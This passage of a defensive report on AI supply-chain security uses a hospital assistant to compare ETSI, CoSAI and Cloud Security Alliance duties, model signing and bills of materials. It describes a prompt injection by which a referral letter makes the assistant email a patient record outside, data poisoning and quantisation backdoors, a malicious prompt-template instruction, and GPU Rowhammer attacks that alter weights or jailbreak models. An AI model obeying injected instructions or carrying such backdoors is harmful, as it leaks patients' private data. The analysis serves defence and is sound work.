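- **Model Provider:** develops, trains and distributes models, including fine-tuned ones.
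- **Orchestrated Service Provider:** supplies the platforms that connect models to a business and govern their use.
- **Application Provider:** builds applications for end-users.
- **AI Customer:** uses AI services inside its own organisation.
- **Cloud Service Provider:** supplies the underlying infrastructure.

The hospital is an AI Customer, and its cloud provider has a separate role. The integrator is an Application Provider, and also a Model Provider if it distributes its fine-tuned model. Version 1.1 of the AI Controls Matrix has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, up from 243 (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). Thirteen cover model security, including the protection of weights. Many of the others come from ordinary cloud security, so a supplier may already have done much of the work. Bregkou calculates that AIC4, the German government's criteria catalogue for AI cloud services,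 fully covers 210 of the 247.

The Cloud Security Alliance sets stricter requirements for contracts than ETSI does. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) requires service agreements to cover at least ten subjects, including logging, incident procedures, changes to the service and the right to audit. An orchestrator should also combine its suppliers' security evidence with its own and give the result to the firm that builds the application. An integrator that bought from an orchestrator that followed this guidance would receive the kind of evidence that ETSI only recommends sharing. But these rules depend on a service agreement, and the integrator has none with the publisher of its open-weight model.

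The alliance's matrix assigns owners to controls, but one control requires the parties to define how they share ownership of all the controls. Much of the accompanying guidance applies to "All Actors". In the controls, SSRM stands for Shared Security Responsibility Model, but the guidance mistakenly expands it as "Supply Chain Security Risk Management". A firm that followed the guidance could write a policy on supplier risk without dividing up any duties.

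### Testing the rule of one accountable party

CoSAI illustrates its rule with a chatbot that serves customers. A prompt injection gets past the chatbot's guardrails, and it exposes personal data from a connected database. Four parties each answer for a part:

| Party | Accountable for |
|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's susceptibility to injection, and documenting its known weaknesses |
| Platform provider | Protections such as the isolation of tenants, which limit the damage |
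| Application developer | Guardrails, checks on input, and controls on the data that the chatbot can reach |
| Deploying organisation | Classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may access, and having incident procedures |

Each of these separate activities has one accountable party, so the example follows the rule, but nobody is accountable for the leak as a whole.

In the earlier example, a referral letter makes the assistant send a patient's record to an outside address. Suppose the publisher had warned in its documentation that the model could follow such instructions, the cloud provider had kept other tenants out, and the integrator had tested its filters against every attack it knew. Suppose also that the hospital had classified its records correctly, and had let the assistant send email because discharge letters have to reach family doctors. All four could then produce evidence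 that they did their part, even though the record was sent to an outside address.

CoSAI wants investigators to ask "which layer's controls failed", but in this case perhaps none did. The danger came from giving one assistant access to private records, text from strangers and a way to send messages out. The hospital could still blame the integrator, which is accountable for the application's safety systems. That might be fair, but the integrator would then be answering partly for the hospital's decision to allow email.

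The accountable party can also depend on how the letter reaches the assistant. In CoSAI's table of prompt types, the customer is accountable for what its users type, and the developer of a finished application is accountable for documents that the application retrieves. The hospital is therefore accountable for the letter if a doctor pastes it into the assistant, but the integrator is accountable if the assistant fetches it from the record system. On a managed platform, responsibility for retrieved documents is "Shared", which breaks the rule of one accountable party.

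A more basic problem is that the framework's summary of operating models gives some layers two incompatible labels. The summary sets the five layers against four types of service, which gives 20 combinations, and has one row for the customer and another for the provider. The provider's row is marked "Provider-managed" in all 20. The customer's row is marked "Customer-owned" in seven, including all five layers when the customer rents infrastructure. These labels conflict because, by CoSAI's definitions, the provider "owns and operates" anything provider-managed, while the customer has full accountability for anything customer-owned and gets no default controls.

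The hospital's integrator rents GPUs, so this summary would make both the integrator and the cloud provider responsible for everything. A more detailed table in the appendix is much better. It assigns the operating system, frameworks, guardrails and monitoring to the customer, and the computing hardware, storage and network to the provider. An integrator that wants to put CoSAI's division into a contract should copy that table.

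CoSAI also departs from its rule elsewhere. A table of evidence lists two accountable parties for three of the five layers, which is defensible if each answers for different components. The treatment of AI agents is harder to defend. CoSAI grades agents from L0, which only provide information, to L5, which make decisions across several domains on their own. Its example of L2 is drafting documents for a person to approve, so that level probably covers the hospital's discharge letters. The application developer becomes accountable for the agent's behaviour at L2, but shares accountability with the supplier of the agent platform at L4 and L5. The rule therefore does not hold for the most independent agents, where clear accountability would be most useful.

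For agents, by contrast, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) proposes an "Agent Owner" who is accountable for all of an agent's actions and cannot pass that accountability to anyone else. The paper acknowledges that the AI Controls Matrix was not designed for agents that delegate work to other agents or use tools across several organisations. Under the proposal, the owner would have to answer for the leaked record even if every supplier had met its own duties.

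### Eight tasks at the hospital

The next table applies ETSI's model and system standard, CoSAI's framework and the AI Controls Matrix to the hospital's assistant. Several entries depend on role definitions that other readers could interpret differently. The ETSI entries show who has to do the work, because ETSI doesn't separate doing the work from being accountable for it.

| Task | ETSI | CoSAI | Cloud Security Alliance |
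|---|---|---|---|
| Keep other tenants out of the GPU's memory | Nobody | Cloud provider | Cloud provider |
| Evaluate the open-weight model before use | Integrator and hospital | Integrator | Integrator |
| Answer for the fine-tuned model | Integrator | Publisher or integrator | Integrator |
| Decide which records each doctor may open | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital |
| Check referral letters for hidden instructions | Integrator and hospital | Integrator or hospital, depending on the letter's route | Integrator |
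| Fix a flaw in the GPU's firmware | Nobody | Cloud provider | Cloud provider |
| Respond when a record leaks | Integrator and hospital, each with its own plan | Hospital | The suppliers jointly |
| Make sure that the layers' protections fit together | Integrator and hospital | Hospital | Each firm for its own part |

The three agree fully on one task, deciding which records a doctor may open. ETSI's platform specification would fill the first gap in its column, but only if the cloud provider chose to follow it.

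A small difference in how "model provider" is defined can change who is accountable for fine-tuning. CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for it and the application developer responsible for carrying it out. That makes sense when a company such as OpenAI offers fine-tuning as a service. But when an integrator downloads a model's weights and fine-tunes them itself, the original publisher could be accountable for changes it never saw. The integrator might count as a model provider too, but CoSAI reserves that label for firms that significantly modify a model "for distribution", and the integrator may run the model without distributing it.

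Two columns of the table list an owner for the firmware flaw, but that owner can't repair it. The chip maker has to write the fix, and none of the three schemes gives chip makers a role. The cloud provider can install the fix when it arrives or take the machine out of service until then. The integrator's contract should specify how long the provider may keep renting out a GPU with a known flaw.

Under ETSI, too many parties are responsible for incident response, because the integrator and the hospital must each have a plan and nothing requires the two plans to be consistent. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidance on supply-chain breaches divides the job among the four supplier roles and leaves out the customer, although the hospital, as the customer, would be the first to hear from worried patients. CoSAI makes the deploying organisation accountable for having procedures but doesn't specify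 who does what during an incident. It suggests loading the framework into an AI model and asking who is responsible for detection, containment and the later stages. The sample question describes a prompt injection that exposes personal data through a customer service chatbot, which is also the framework's main example.

The last task matters most, because the argument that separate guarantees add up to a secure whole depends on it. ETSI requires developers and system operators to ensure that the system withstands attacks. This duty covers the whole assistant, but it falls on both firms at once. CoSAI recommends that the organisation adopting the framework set up an internal governance committee, with an executive sponsor and a lead for each layer. Under the AI Controls Matrix, each organisation should implement and audit its own portion.

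### The objection that modular supply chains let everyone disown the whole

Some scholars think dividing a system into modules is part of the problem. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023). Many did not think the questions in responsible-AI guidelines were theirs to answer, and some believed the work belonged to the next or the previous person in the chain. Modular software encourages this attitude because an engineer can build a component without knowing what anyone will use it for.

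Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023) that several firms together produce the outcomes of an algorithmic supply chain, but each firm can see only part of the chain. They call the limit of a firm's view its "accountability horizon". The hospital can see the integrator and perhaps the cloud provider, but probably not the organisations that collected the model's training data.

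The objection implies that a responsibility table could make matters worse. The integrator's engineers could cite it to show that the publisher is responsible for the model's weaknesses, and the publisher could cite it to show that the integrator is responsible for guardrails.

CoSAI starts from a similar observation but reaches the opposite conclusion. It writes that after an incident, the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames the tenant, and the application team blames the model's limitations. CoSAI attributes this to unclear ownership and expects it to stop once every component has a named owner with evidence to show. It also recommends rehearsing incidents with suppliers and writing the division of duties into contracts, and it warns that handovers fail when nobody has "full-stack oversight".

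A table of duties works well for tasks that firms simply forget, because an empty cell will show that nobody has evaluated the model. It helps less with the problem Widder and Nafus describe, where engineers knew which module was theirs and looked no further. Of the parts of CoSAI's framework, the governance committee addresses this problem most directly, since its job is to look across the layers. But the hospital's committee can demand answers only from firms that have a contract with the hospital, which here means the integrator.

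The integrator is therefore best placed to take responsibility for how the parts work together, because it chose the model, rents the machines and connected the assistant to the record system. The contract could make it accountable for the assistant's behaviour, including faults in anything it buys or downloads, while the hospital keeps the decisions about who may see records and what the assistant may do with them. The integrator would charge more for taking on that risk. It can't force the publisher to fix a flawed model, but it can replace the model, and the contract would give it a reason to do so.

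## Knowing where a model came from, and what that does not show

To answer for faults in a model it downloaded, the integrator has to know exactly which model it has and where it came from. Four kinds of record can help.

| Record | What it is | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | A short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents | Is this file identical to that one? |
| Signature | A mark that only the holder of a private key can make, and that anyone with the matching public key can check | Who vouches for this file? |
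| Provenance record | A statement of the process and inputs that produced a model | How did its developer make it? |
| Model bill of materials | A structured list of the data, base models and other ingredients | What went into it? |

Anyone who has the files can check a hash or a signature, but a provenance record or a bill of materials describes past events that perhaps only the developer saw. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends that developers sign these statements too. A signed statement can still be false, but the signature shows who made it, so buyers can stop trusting a developer who turns out to have lied.

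### Signing and checking a set of weights

Besides the weights, a model usually comes with configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model processes. If the publisher signed each file separately, someone could combine correctly signed files from different versions. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released a format that covers the whole set with one signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, which would work like this for the hospital's model:

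1. The publisher's signing program hashes every file and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. The program signs the manifest with the publisher's private key. It saves the signature in a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
3. The integrator downloads everything. Its verification program checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the key belongs to the publisher the integrator expected.
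4. The program hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest. If any file differs, verification fails.

The identity check in step 3 is easy to neglect. An attacker who alters the weights can sign the altered set with his own key, and that signature will be valid. OMS works with company certificates, self-signed certificates, bare keys or Sigstore, a service that issues short-lived certificates tied to a signer's online identity. With a bare key, the integrator needs a separate, trustworthy way to confirm that the key belongs to the publisher.

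CoSAI advises developers to sign a model as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with it between the end of training and publication. Users should verify the model straight after downloading it and again just before loading it into memory. Hashing hundreds of gigabytes takes time, so a program can hash the files in parallel, or portions of a very large file separately.

According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. HiddenLayer, a security firm that helped to write the OMS specification, says Google's Kaggle hub is also adopting it. An integrator that chooses a model from somewhere else may still find no signature to check. When OMS came out, its fields for extra information, such as the sources of training data, did not work yet. A signature without this information identifies who released the files and shows that nobody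 has changed them since.

CoSAI overstates the protection when it writes that signing makes developers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". If the hospital's model turned out to be dangerous, the signature would be good evidence that the publisher had released that exact file, which would help anyone suing the publisher.

### Certifying the list of ingredients

ETSI's platform specification recommends a service that certifies entries in a model's bill of materials. Suppose the cloud provider offers it, and the integrator uses it while fine-tuning the hospital's model. ETSI describes six steps:

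1. The integrator's training program sends details to the platform's bill-of-materials module. They might include the name of the base model, a hash of the medical text and the identity of the server.
2. The module passes the details to a second module, which handles integrity protection.
3. The integrity module calculates a hash or a signature from them.
4. It returns the result to the bill-of-materials module.
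5. The bill-of-materials module builds a proof manifest from the result.
6. It sends the manifest back to the training program.

The platform has to supply and protect the key, so the integrator cannot edit an entry later and keep the same proof. But none of the six steps compares the details with what happened in training. If a programmer enters the wrong dataset by mistake, the platform will still certify the entry.

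ETSI excludes the format of the proof from the specification's scope. It says the format needs more research and standardisation before bills of materials for models can be widely used. Until then, an auditor's software may be able to read one cloud provider's proofs but not another's.

ETSI also warns that these lists can help attackers by making an attack quicker and cheaper to prepare. If the hospital published the name of its assistant's base model, an attacker could download the same open weights and practise on them in private. ETSI suggests dividing the entries into public and private classes, and protecting the private ones with access controls and encryption. It advises developers to choose entries that suit the application instead of listing everything. That is sensible, but the hospital's security staff will probably need the private entries most, so the contract should give them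 access.

### CycloneDX, SPDX and government guidance

The two dominant file formats are CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. CycloneDX lists a model as one type of software component and attaches a model card, a short description of the model's purpose, performance and limits. SPDX 3 has one set of fields for AI models and another for datasets. ETSI based its outline of a model's bill of materials on CycloneDX 1.7. It wrote in May 2026 that SPDX 3.0 "will include" one, although SPDX 3.0 had been released with its AI fields in 2024. The version of SPDX published as an international standard, ISO/IEC 5962:2021, predates those fields. A hospital that asked its supplier for "the ISO format" could therefore get a list with no dedicated fields for training data.

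The formats determine how to write an entry, while governments have been working on which entries a list should contain. BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set out the concept in June 2025. The G7 (2026) published minimum elements for AI on 12 May 2026, after work led by the Italian and German cybersecurity agencies. France's agency described them as guidance on what buyers can reasonably expect, and expects the document to change as AI develops (ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026)).

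In July, the US agency CISA and 17 partner agencies updated their guidance for all software. The updated guidance, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), applies to AI software but leaves any AI-specific entries to other documents.

| Document | What it contributes | Main limit for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| CycloneDX 1.7 | A format that links a model to its model card | Nobody has to fill in every field |
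| SPDX 3 | A format with separate fields for models and datasets | The ISO version is older and lacks them |
| G7 minimum elements | Entries that a list for an AI system should contain | Guidance only, and likely to change |
| CISA minimum elements | A hash for every component and a signature from the list's author | Does not cover what is special about AI |

In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif objects that CycloneDX and SPDX record a model's lineage without cryptographic verification. CISA's new signature field partly answers this objection by letting a reader confirm who wrote the component list. But the author may not be the firm that made the component. The integrator could write and sign a list for the publisher's model while knowing little about how the publisher trained it.

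CISA also wants authors to mark unknown information explicitly, and many models would have a lot of it. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the records of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, the main hub for open models. Only 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named any training dataset. Most of these models probably have few users, as only 7.7% had received a "like", and popular models may be better documented. Integrators should still expect gaps. An entry marked "unknown" is more useful than a missing one, because the integrator can then ask the publisher for the answer or choose another model.

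### Who has to check the hash

ETSI's two standards don't fit together well on integrity checks. Under provision 5.2.4-1.2 of its standard for models and systems, developers "shall" publish hashes of any model components they make available to others. Under clause 5.1.3.2 of the platform specification, a platform only "should" support checking a model's integrity before running it. So the publisher of the hospital's model could release a hash, and the integrator could still rent a fully compliant platform that offers no way to check the model against it. ETSI's table linking the two standards has no row for the hash provision.

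ETSI writes that the hashes let others verify a component's "authenticity", but a hash can't do that alone. An attacker who takes over the model's download page can replace both the weights and the hash, and the two will match. A signature from a known key would expose the swap, but ETSI doesn't require one.

No provision requires a named party to compare the hash with the file. The nearest is 5.2.1-2, which requires developers, data custodians and system operators to have processes and tools to "track, authenticate, manage version control and secure their assets". Depending on how strictly they read this, assessors could require a check of every downloaded model or accept a written procedure that nobody follows. CoSAI is clearer and tells whoever uses a model to verify it. Hubs can check signatures when developers upload models, but CoSAI regards this as a small benefit to users, who should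 verify the files anyway.

In the hospital's case, the integrator should run both checks, because it chooses the publisher and knows which version it tested. It can run the first check on its own computers. The second happens just before the model loads, and requires either the cloud provider's cooperation or the integrator's own verification code inside the rented machine. If the integrator already uses attestation, it can include the model's hash in that check.

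### A correctly signed model trained on poisoned data

Data poisoning means planting malicious examples in a model's training data. The attacker often aims to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

Earlier research assumed that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this by training models of different sizes on data that included malicious documents. According to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 poisoned documents compromised models of every size to a similar degree, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. If the attacker had needed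 a fixed percentage of the data, the largest model would have required more than 5,000 poisoned documents. The team found the same pattern when it poisoned fine-tuning data.

Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where publishing 250 pages costs little. Suppose a few hundred poisoned pages ended up in the training data of the hospital's model and gave it a backdoor. The model's publisher could still sign the weights correctly, and its provenance record could truthfully list every page. The integrator would verify both the signature and the record, then install the backdoored model.

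ETSI accepts that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, so it has a rule on recording where public training data came from. It recommends that the record include the address of each page and the time of collection. Once someone identifies the malicious pages, a developer with this record can check whether it used them. The integrator should keep the same record for its medical text, because fine-tuning gives an attacker a second opportunity and the text may come from many clinics and journals.

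An attacker could also break into the developer's training cluster. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that the resulting model could still carry valid provenance, because the developer's legitimate systems would have produced and signed it. With ordinary software, an outsider can often catch this kind of attack by rebuilding the program from its source code and comparing hashes. This doesn't work for training, because small differences in the order of GPU calculations accumulate over millions of steps. Two runs that nobody tampered with therefore produce different weights, so a mismatch doesn't prove an attack.

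Cesarano and Monperrus propose rerunning the steps that give repeatable results, such as preparing the data and converting the finished model, and relying on signed evidence only for training. This would give an attacker fewer places to tamper unnoticed, but it wouldn't help against poisoned web pages, because every step would still run correctly on the bad data.

### A model that misbehaves only after compression

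Suppose the integrator wants to fit the model into its 40-gigabyte share of a GPU. It can use quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A common method divides the weights into blocks, chooses a scale for each block, and replaces each weight with a small whole number called a code. The program later recovers an approximate weight:

weight ≈ scale × code

With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.48 becomes code 5, and the program reads it back as 0.5. Errors of this size usually do little harm, but a malicious developer can exploit them. For example, a toy model might reveal a patient's record whenever two of its weights add up to 1 or more. If both weights are 0.48, the total is 0.96 and the model does not reveal the record. After compression both become 0.5, the total reaches 1, and the model reveals it.

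Researchers have built attacks on this principle against real models. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) lists several in which a model behaves normally at full precision but maliciously after it is compressed. It is less certain how reliably these attacks work outside the original experiments. When Liu and Tsai ran the code for one of them, Mind the Gap, on a model with half a billion parameters, the attack did not work. That was a preliminary run on a very small model, so it is only weak evidence that larger models are safe.

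In such an attack, the publisher's signature is valid and the person who compresses the model does nothing wrong. Only tests of the compressed model, not of the original weights, could expose the behaviour, and they could still miss it if it needs a trigger.

### Checking the firm that did the compression

The integrator may use a version of the model that someone else compressed. Volunteers and companies publish compressed versions of popular models, often in a file format called GGUF. The original publisher's signature covers only the original weights, so it doesn't show whether whoever compressed the model also altered it. That person or company can sign the compressed file too, but a valid signature doesn't prove that the signer was honest. To check that the compressed file faithfully represents the original, somebody has to repeat the compression and compare the results.

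Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF collections on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained suitable files. For 148 of these, the original weights and any calibration data were probably obtainable. None recorded the compiler, the type of processor and the settings used to build the compression program, and the file format has no field for them. An outsider could verify none of the 198 under a protocol that requires a full record of the inputs.

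Repeating the work is sometimes possible. The pair tried to reproduce eight compressed files made from four models by one well-known volunteer, who documents his work unusually well. They reproduced one file exactly using only what the model's description page disclosed. After supplying two missing details, a compiler setting and the precision used for each part of the model, they reproduced seven of the eight on x86 processors and five on Arm processors.

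The compiler setting matters because it can change when results are rounded. Suppose a computer keeps two significant figures and calculates 1.2 × 1.2 + 0.04. If it rounds after each operation, it gets 1.4 for the multiplication and 1.4 again for the sum. If the compiler has fused the two operations into one, the computer rounds only once, from 1.48 to 1.5. A difference like this can change the scale that the compression program chooses for a block, and therefore the codes it stores.

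The effect on quality was tiny. Liu and Tsai's two versions of one model scored 10.750 and 10.744 on a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But a dishonest volunteer could pass off deliberate edits as honest differences, because a checker who doesn't know which settings the volunteer used has to tolerate some mismatches. In a model with 1.1 billion compressed weights, that tolerance could conceal about two million small edits scattered at random.

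Liu and Tsai made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by slightly changing the numbers that represent a single word. Their statistical tests did not detect the change. The method worked on two of the three prompts they tried.

Checking a random sample of the file is cheaper but easy to evade. If an attacker has altered m of N blocks and the checker examines k of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

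P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks from N. If the file has a million blocks and the checker examines 10,000, the checker has about a 63% chance of detecting an attacker who altered 100 blocks, but only a 1% chance if the attacker altered one.

Switching off fused operations made each of the four types of compression that Liu and Tsai compared produce the same output on both processor families. There is then only one correct output, so any edit shows up as a different hash. The popular compression program llama.cpp did not use this setting by default, and a proposal to add it was still open in September 2026. Liu and Tsai also found an exception in an older release, where blocks containing only zeros came out differently on the two families, so the volunteer still has to record the version and settings.

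Some methods also use a calibration file, which the volunteer creates by running the model on sample text to find which weights matter most. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate one from the same text, and none of the 186 entries matched exactly. Using their version changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors (blocks of weights). Naming the sample text is therefore not enough, and the volunteer has to publish the calibration file and its hash.

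### Changes made by compilers and prompt templates

Before a model runs on a particular GPU, software often compiles it into a form suited to that chip. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that compilation and compression each produce a new artefact that keeps the old name. A "70-billion-parameter Llama 3" on the integrator's test machine and one on the rented GPU may therefore calculate slightly different numbers. Updating the GPU driver or the program that serves the model can also change the numbers, even if the weights file and its hash stay the same. Most of these differences are probably harmless, but they matter most when the model is almost evenly split between two answers, such as whether or not to obey an instruction in a referral letter.

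A prompt template can change behaviour much more. It is a small file that combines the operator's standing instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents into the text that the model receives. Attackers can plant a backdoor in the template without changing the weights, which would still match their hash. For example, an altered template could add the instruction "include the patient's full history" whenever a doctor asked for a letter to a certain clinic.

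Developers often edit templates after signing a model, or leave them out of the signature. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this. Signing the whole bundle of weights, code and metadata, and verifying all of it when the model runs, prevents the attack. OMS can already cover a whole bundle, so the obstacle is mostly that model publishers tend to treat templates as settings anyone may adjust.

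The integrator will want to improve its instructions as doctors report problems, so it can't freeze everything, but it can require a new signature for each change. ETSI recommends that developers log changes to system prompts and other settings that affect how a system works. The log would help an investigator afterwards, but it would not stop an altered template from running.

### Signing and testing what actually runs

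The publisher tested the original weights with its own software and template. The hospital's doctors use a fine-tuned and compressed version of the model on a rented GPU, with a template that the integrator wrote. The publisher's results are useful for choosing a model, but they do not show how the hospital's assistant performs.

Each conversion therefore needs its own signature and tests. CoSAI asks for a new signature whenever somebody retrains, fine-tunes or compresses a model. Liu and Tsai specify what the signed record of a compression should contain: the hash of the original weights, the method, the calibration file, the build settings, and the template and other files that accompany the weights. Anyone can then repeat the compression and expose a dishonest volunteer. Tests are still necessary because, if somebody designed the model to misbehave, repeating the compression would reproduce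 the misbehaviour.

ETSI's wording arguably requires much of this already. A firm that compresses a model has adapted it, which makes the firm a developer with duties to publish hashes and test before release. But ETSI never mentions compression. It only recommends retesting after a "major" update, and an integrator could decide that compression is a minor one.

For the hospital, the integrator could proceed in this order:

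1. Verify the publisher's signature on the original weights.
2. Fine-tune and compress the model, keeping the records needed to repeat the compression.
3. Test the compressed model on the rented type of GPU, with the template, serving software and safety filters that doctors will use.
4. Sign a list of the exact versions that passed.
5. Refuse to start the assistant if any item differs from the list.

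Programmers call such a list for ordinary software a lockfile, and Cesarano and Monperrus argue that AI systems need an equivalent. Running every test after every change would be slow and expensive, so the integrator could reasonably run a short set after a driver update and the full set after changing the model, the compression or the template.

A customer that uses a hosted model cannot build a complete list, because it never receives the weights and so cannot hash them. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, and customers could not return to the earlier version. If the integrator had chosen a hosted model for the hospital, its contract should have named a fixed version and required the provider to give notice and a period of overlap before withdrawing it. The integrator would still have had to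 trust the provider's assurance that the version had not changed, so it should have rerun a few of its own tests every day.

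## Hardware and isolation faults that reach the model

The integrator's signature check confirms that the right model file is on the disk. When the assistant starts, the machine copies the weights from that file into the GPU's memory, and the GPU may use the copy for weeks. A hardware fault, whether accidental or caused by an attacker, can change the copy and leave the file intact, so checking the file's signature again would not reveal the damage.

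### Flipping a bit without touching it

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh every row many times a second. Opening a row to read it makes the charge in neighbouring rows leak slightly faster. If a program opens the same row often enough between two refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose its charge, which flips its bit. Engineers call this effect Rowhammer.

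The program can damage a memory row without permission to read or write it. One tenant can therefore alter another's data even when the cloud provider's access controls work as designed.

The problem has grown as chip makers have packed memory cells more tightly. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues cite tests in which the first bit flips appeared after about 139,000 openings of a row in DDR3 memory, 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4, which is used in mobile devices. Memory makers added a defence that looks for heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around it.

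For a decade this was a problem of ordinary computer memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first bit flips in the memory of a separate graphics card, the NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud providers also rent out. They tested four banks, which are sections of a memory chip, for about 30 hours each and found eight flips. The attack assumed that attacker and victim took turns on the same GPU and that the GPU's error correction was off.

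The team used the eight flips to attack image-recognition models. A single flip cut the accuracy of one model, ResNet50, from 80.26% to 0.08%. The test has 1,000 categories, so random guessing would score about 0.1%. This drop was the worst result of 50 attempts, each of which placed a different weight on the faulty cell, but averaged over five models, eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of the original accuracy.

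### Why one bit is enough

The models stored each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign, five for an exponent and ten for a fraction. For ordinary values, the computer reads them like this:

weight = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction/1024)

A weight of 0.0625, which is 2 to the power of −4, has a stored exponent of 11, or 01011 in binary. The leftmost exponent bit is worth 16, so flipping it from 0 to 1 gives 11011, or 27. The weight becomes 2 to the power of 12, or 4,096, which is 65,536 times its original value.

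Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. If a unit has 1,000 inputs of size 1 and weights of 0.0625 with random signs, the total is typically around 2 in magnitude. If one weight becomes 4,096, its term alone is about 2,000 times larger than the usual total, and the unit passes the result on to the next layer.

Any weight smaller than 2 has a 0 in the leftmost exponent bit, and most trained weights are much smaller than that. An attacker who can flip this bit from 0 to 1 can therefore target almost any weight. Which bit flips matters far more than which weight it is in. Two of the four flips that GPUHammer tested on models were in the fraction, where they could change a weight by about 6% at most, and ResNet50 still scored 80.24%.

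The hospital's compressed model is less exposed but still vulnerable. A bit flip in one of the small codes that store its weights can only change that weight to another value the code can represent. But compression formats often store each block's scale as a 16-bit number of the kind above, and a flip in the scale's exponent could multiply every weight in the block by 65,536.

Doctors would quickly notice an assistant that wrote nonsense, and the integrator could reload the model from the signed file. A more careful attacker could change the model in a way that is harder to spot. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that used bit flips to jailbreak large language models, which means making them ignore restrictions their developers trained into them. An assistant altered in this way might still write fluent discharge letters.

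### From the model to the whole machine

In April 2026, researchers disclosed GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, three attacks that went beyond damaging a model. All three corrupted page tables, the records that determine which parts of memory each program may use. NVIDIA's GPUs keep these tables in the same memory as programs' data, so a bit flip in the right place can give one program access to another's memory.

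Two protections matter when comparing the results. Error-correcting code (ECC) adds check bits that let the GPU repair small errors. An input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) limits which parts of the host computer's main memory a device such as a GPU can reach.

| Attack | Cards on which bits flipped | Flips reported | ECC | IOMMU | What the attacker reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 8 in four banks | Off | Not relevant | Another user's model weights |
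| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 5.6 per bank | Off | On | All GPU memory and control of the host |
| GDDRHammer | Nearly all RTX A6000s tested | 129 per bank on average | Off | Off | All GPU and host memory |
| GeForge | RTX 3060 and RTX A6000 | Over 1,100 in total on the RTX 3060 | Off | Off | All GPU and host memory |

GPUBreach leaked secret encryption keys and a language model's weights from GPU memory. It also changed one instruction in a widely used NVIDIA mathematics library, which cut image models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. This change left the weights intact, so comparing them with the signed file would not have detected it.

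The same attack gained full control of the host even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU restricted the GPU to its permitted areas of main memory, but NVIDIA's driver kept some of its own data in those areas and trusted it, even though an attacker who controlled the GPU could change it. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), GDDRHammer and GeForge worked only with the IOMMU disabled, which is the default in many machines' start-up settings.

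Flip counts from different papers are hard to compare. *GDDRHammer* reports an average of 129 flips per bank, while *GeForge* reports a total for the whole RTX 3060 card. A later comparison by the Toronto group behind GPUHammer and GPUBreach lists 94.8 flips per bank for GDDRHammer, and 2.2 for GeForge on an A6000. The GDDRHammer study is the best evidence of how common the weakness is because it covered 25 cards, whereas GPUHammer found flips on one.

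The vendors' response was modest. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reports that after GPUHammer, NVIDIA issued a notice advising customers to switch on ECC. The GPUBreach team informed NVIDIA in November 2025, and the company replied that it might update that notice. Google paid the team a $600 bounty. ECC stopped all four attacks, so the advice was sound at the time, but many customers weren't following it. The team found two cloud providers that rented out cards of this type with ECC off by default.

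### GPUThor and the limits of error correction

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then defeated ECC as well. With ECC off, its attack caused 72,768 to 377,552 bit flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards (the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000), compared with 16 per gigabyte for GPUHammer.

ECC on these cards appears to protect each 16-byte block separately. It can repair one flipped bit in a block, and it can detect two but not repair them. Three flips can look like a single error elsewhere, in which case the GPU changes a healthy bit and continues with corrupted data.

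If n flips fall at random among N blocks, the expected number of pairs that share a block is roughly:

pairs ≈ n² / 2N

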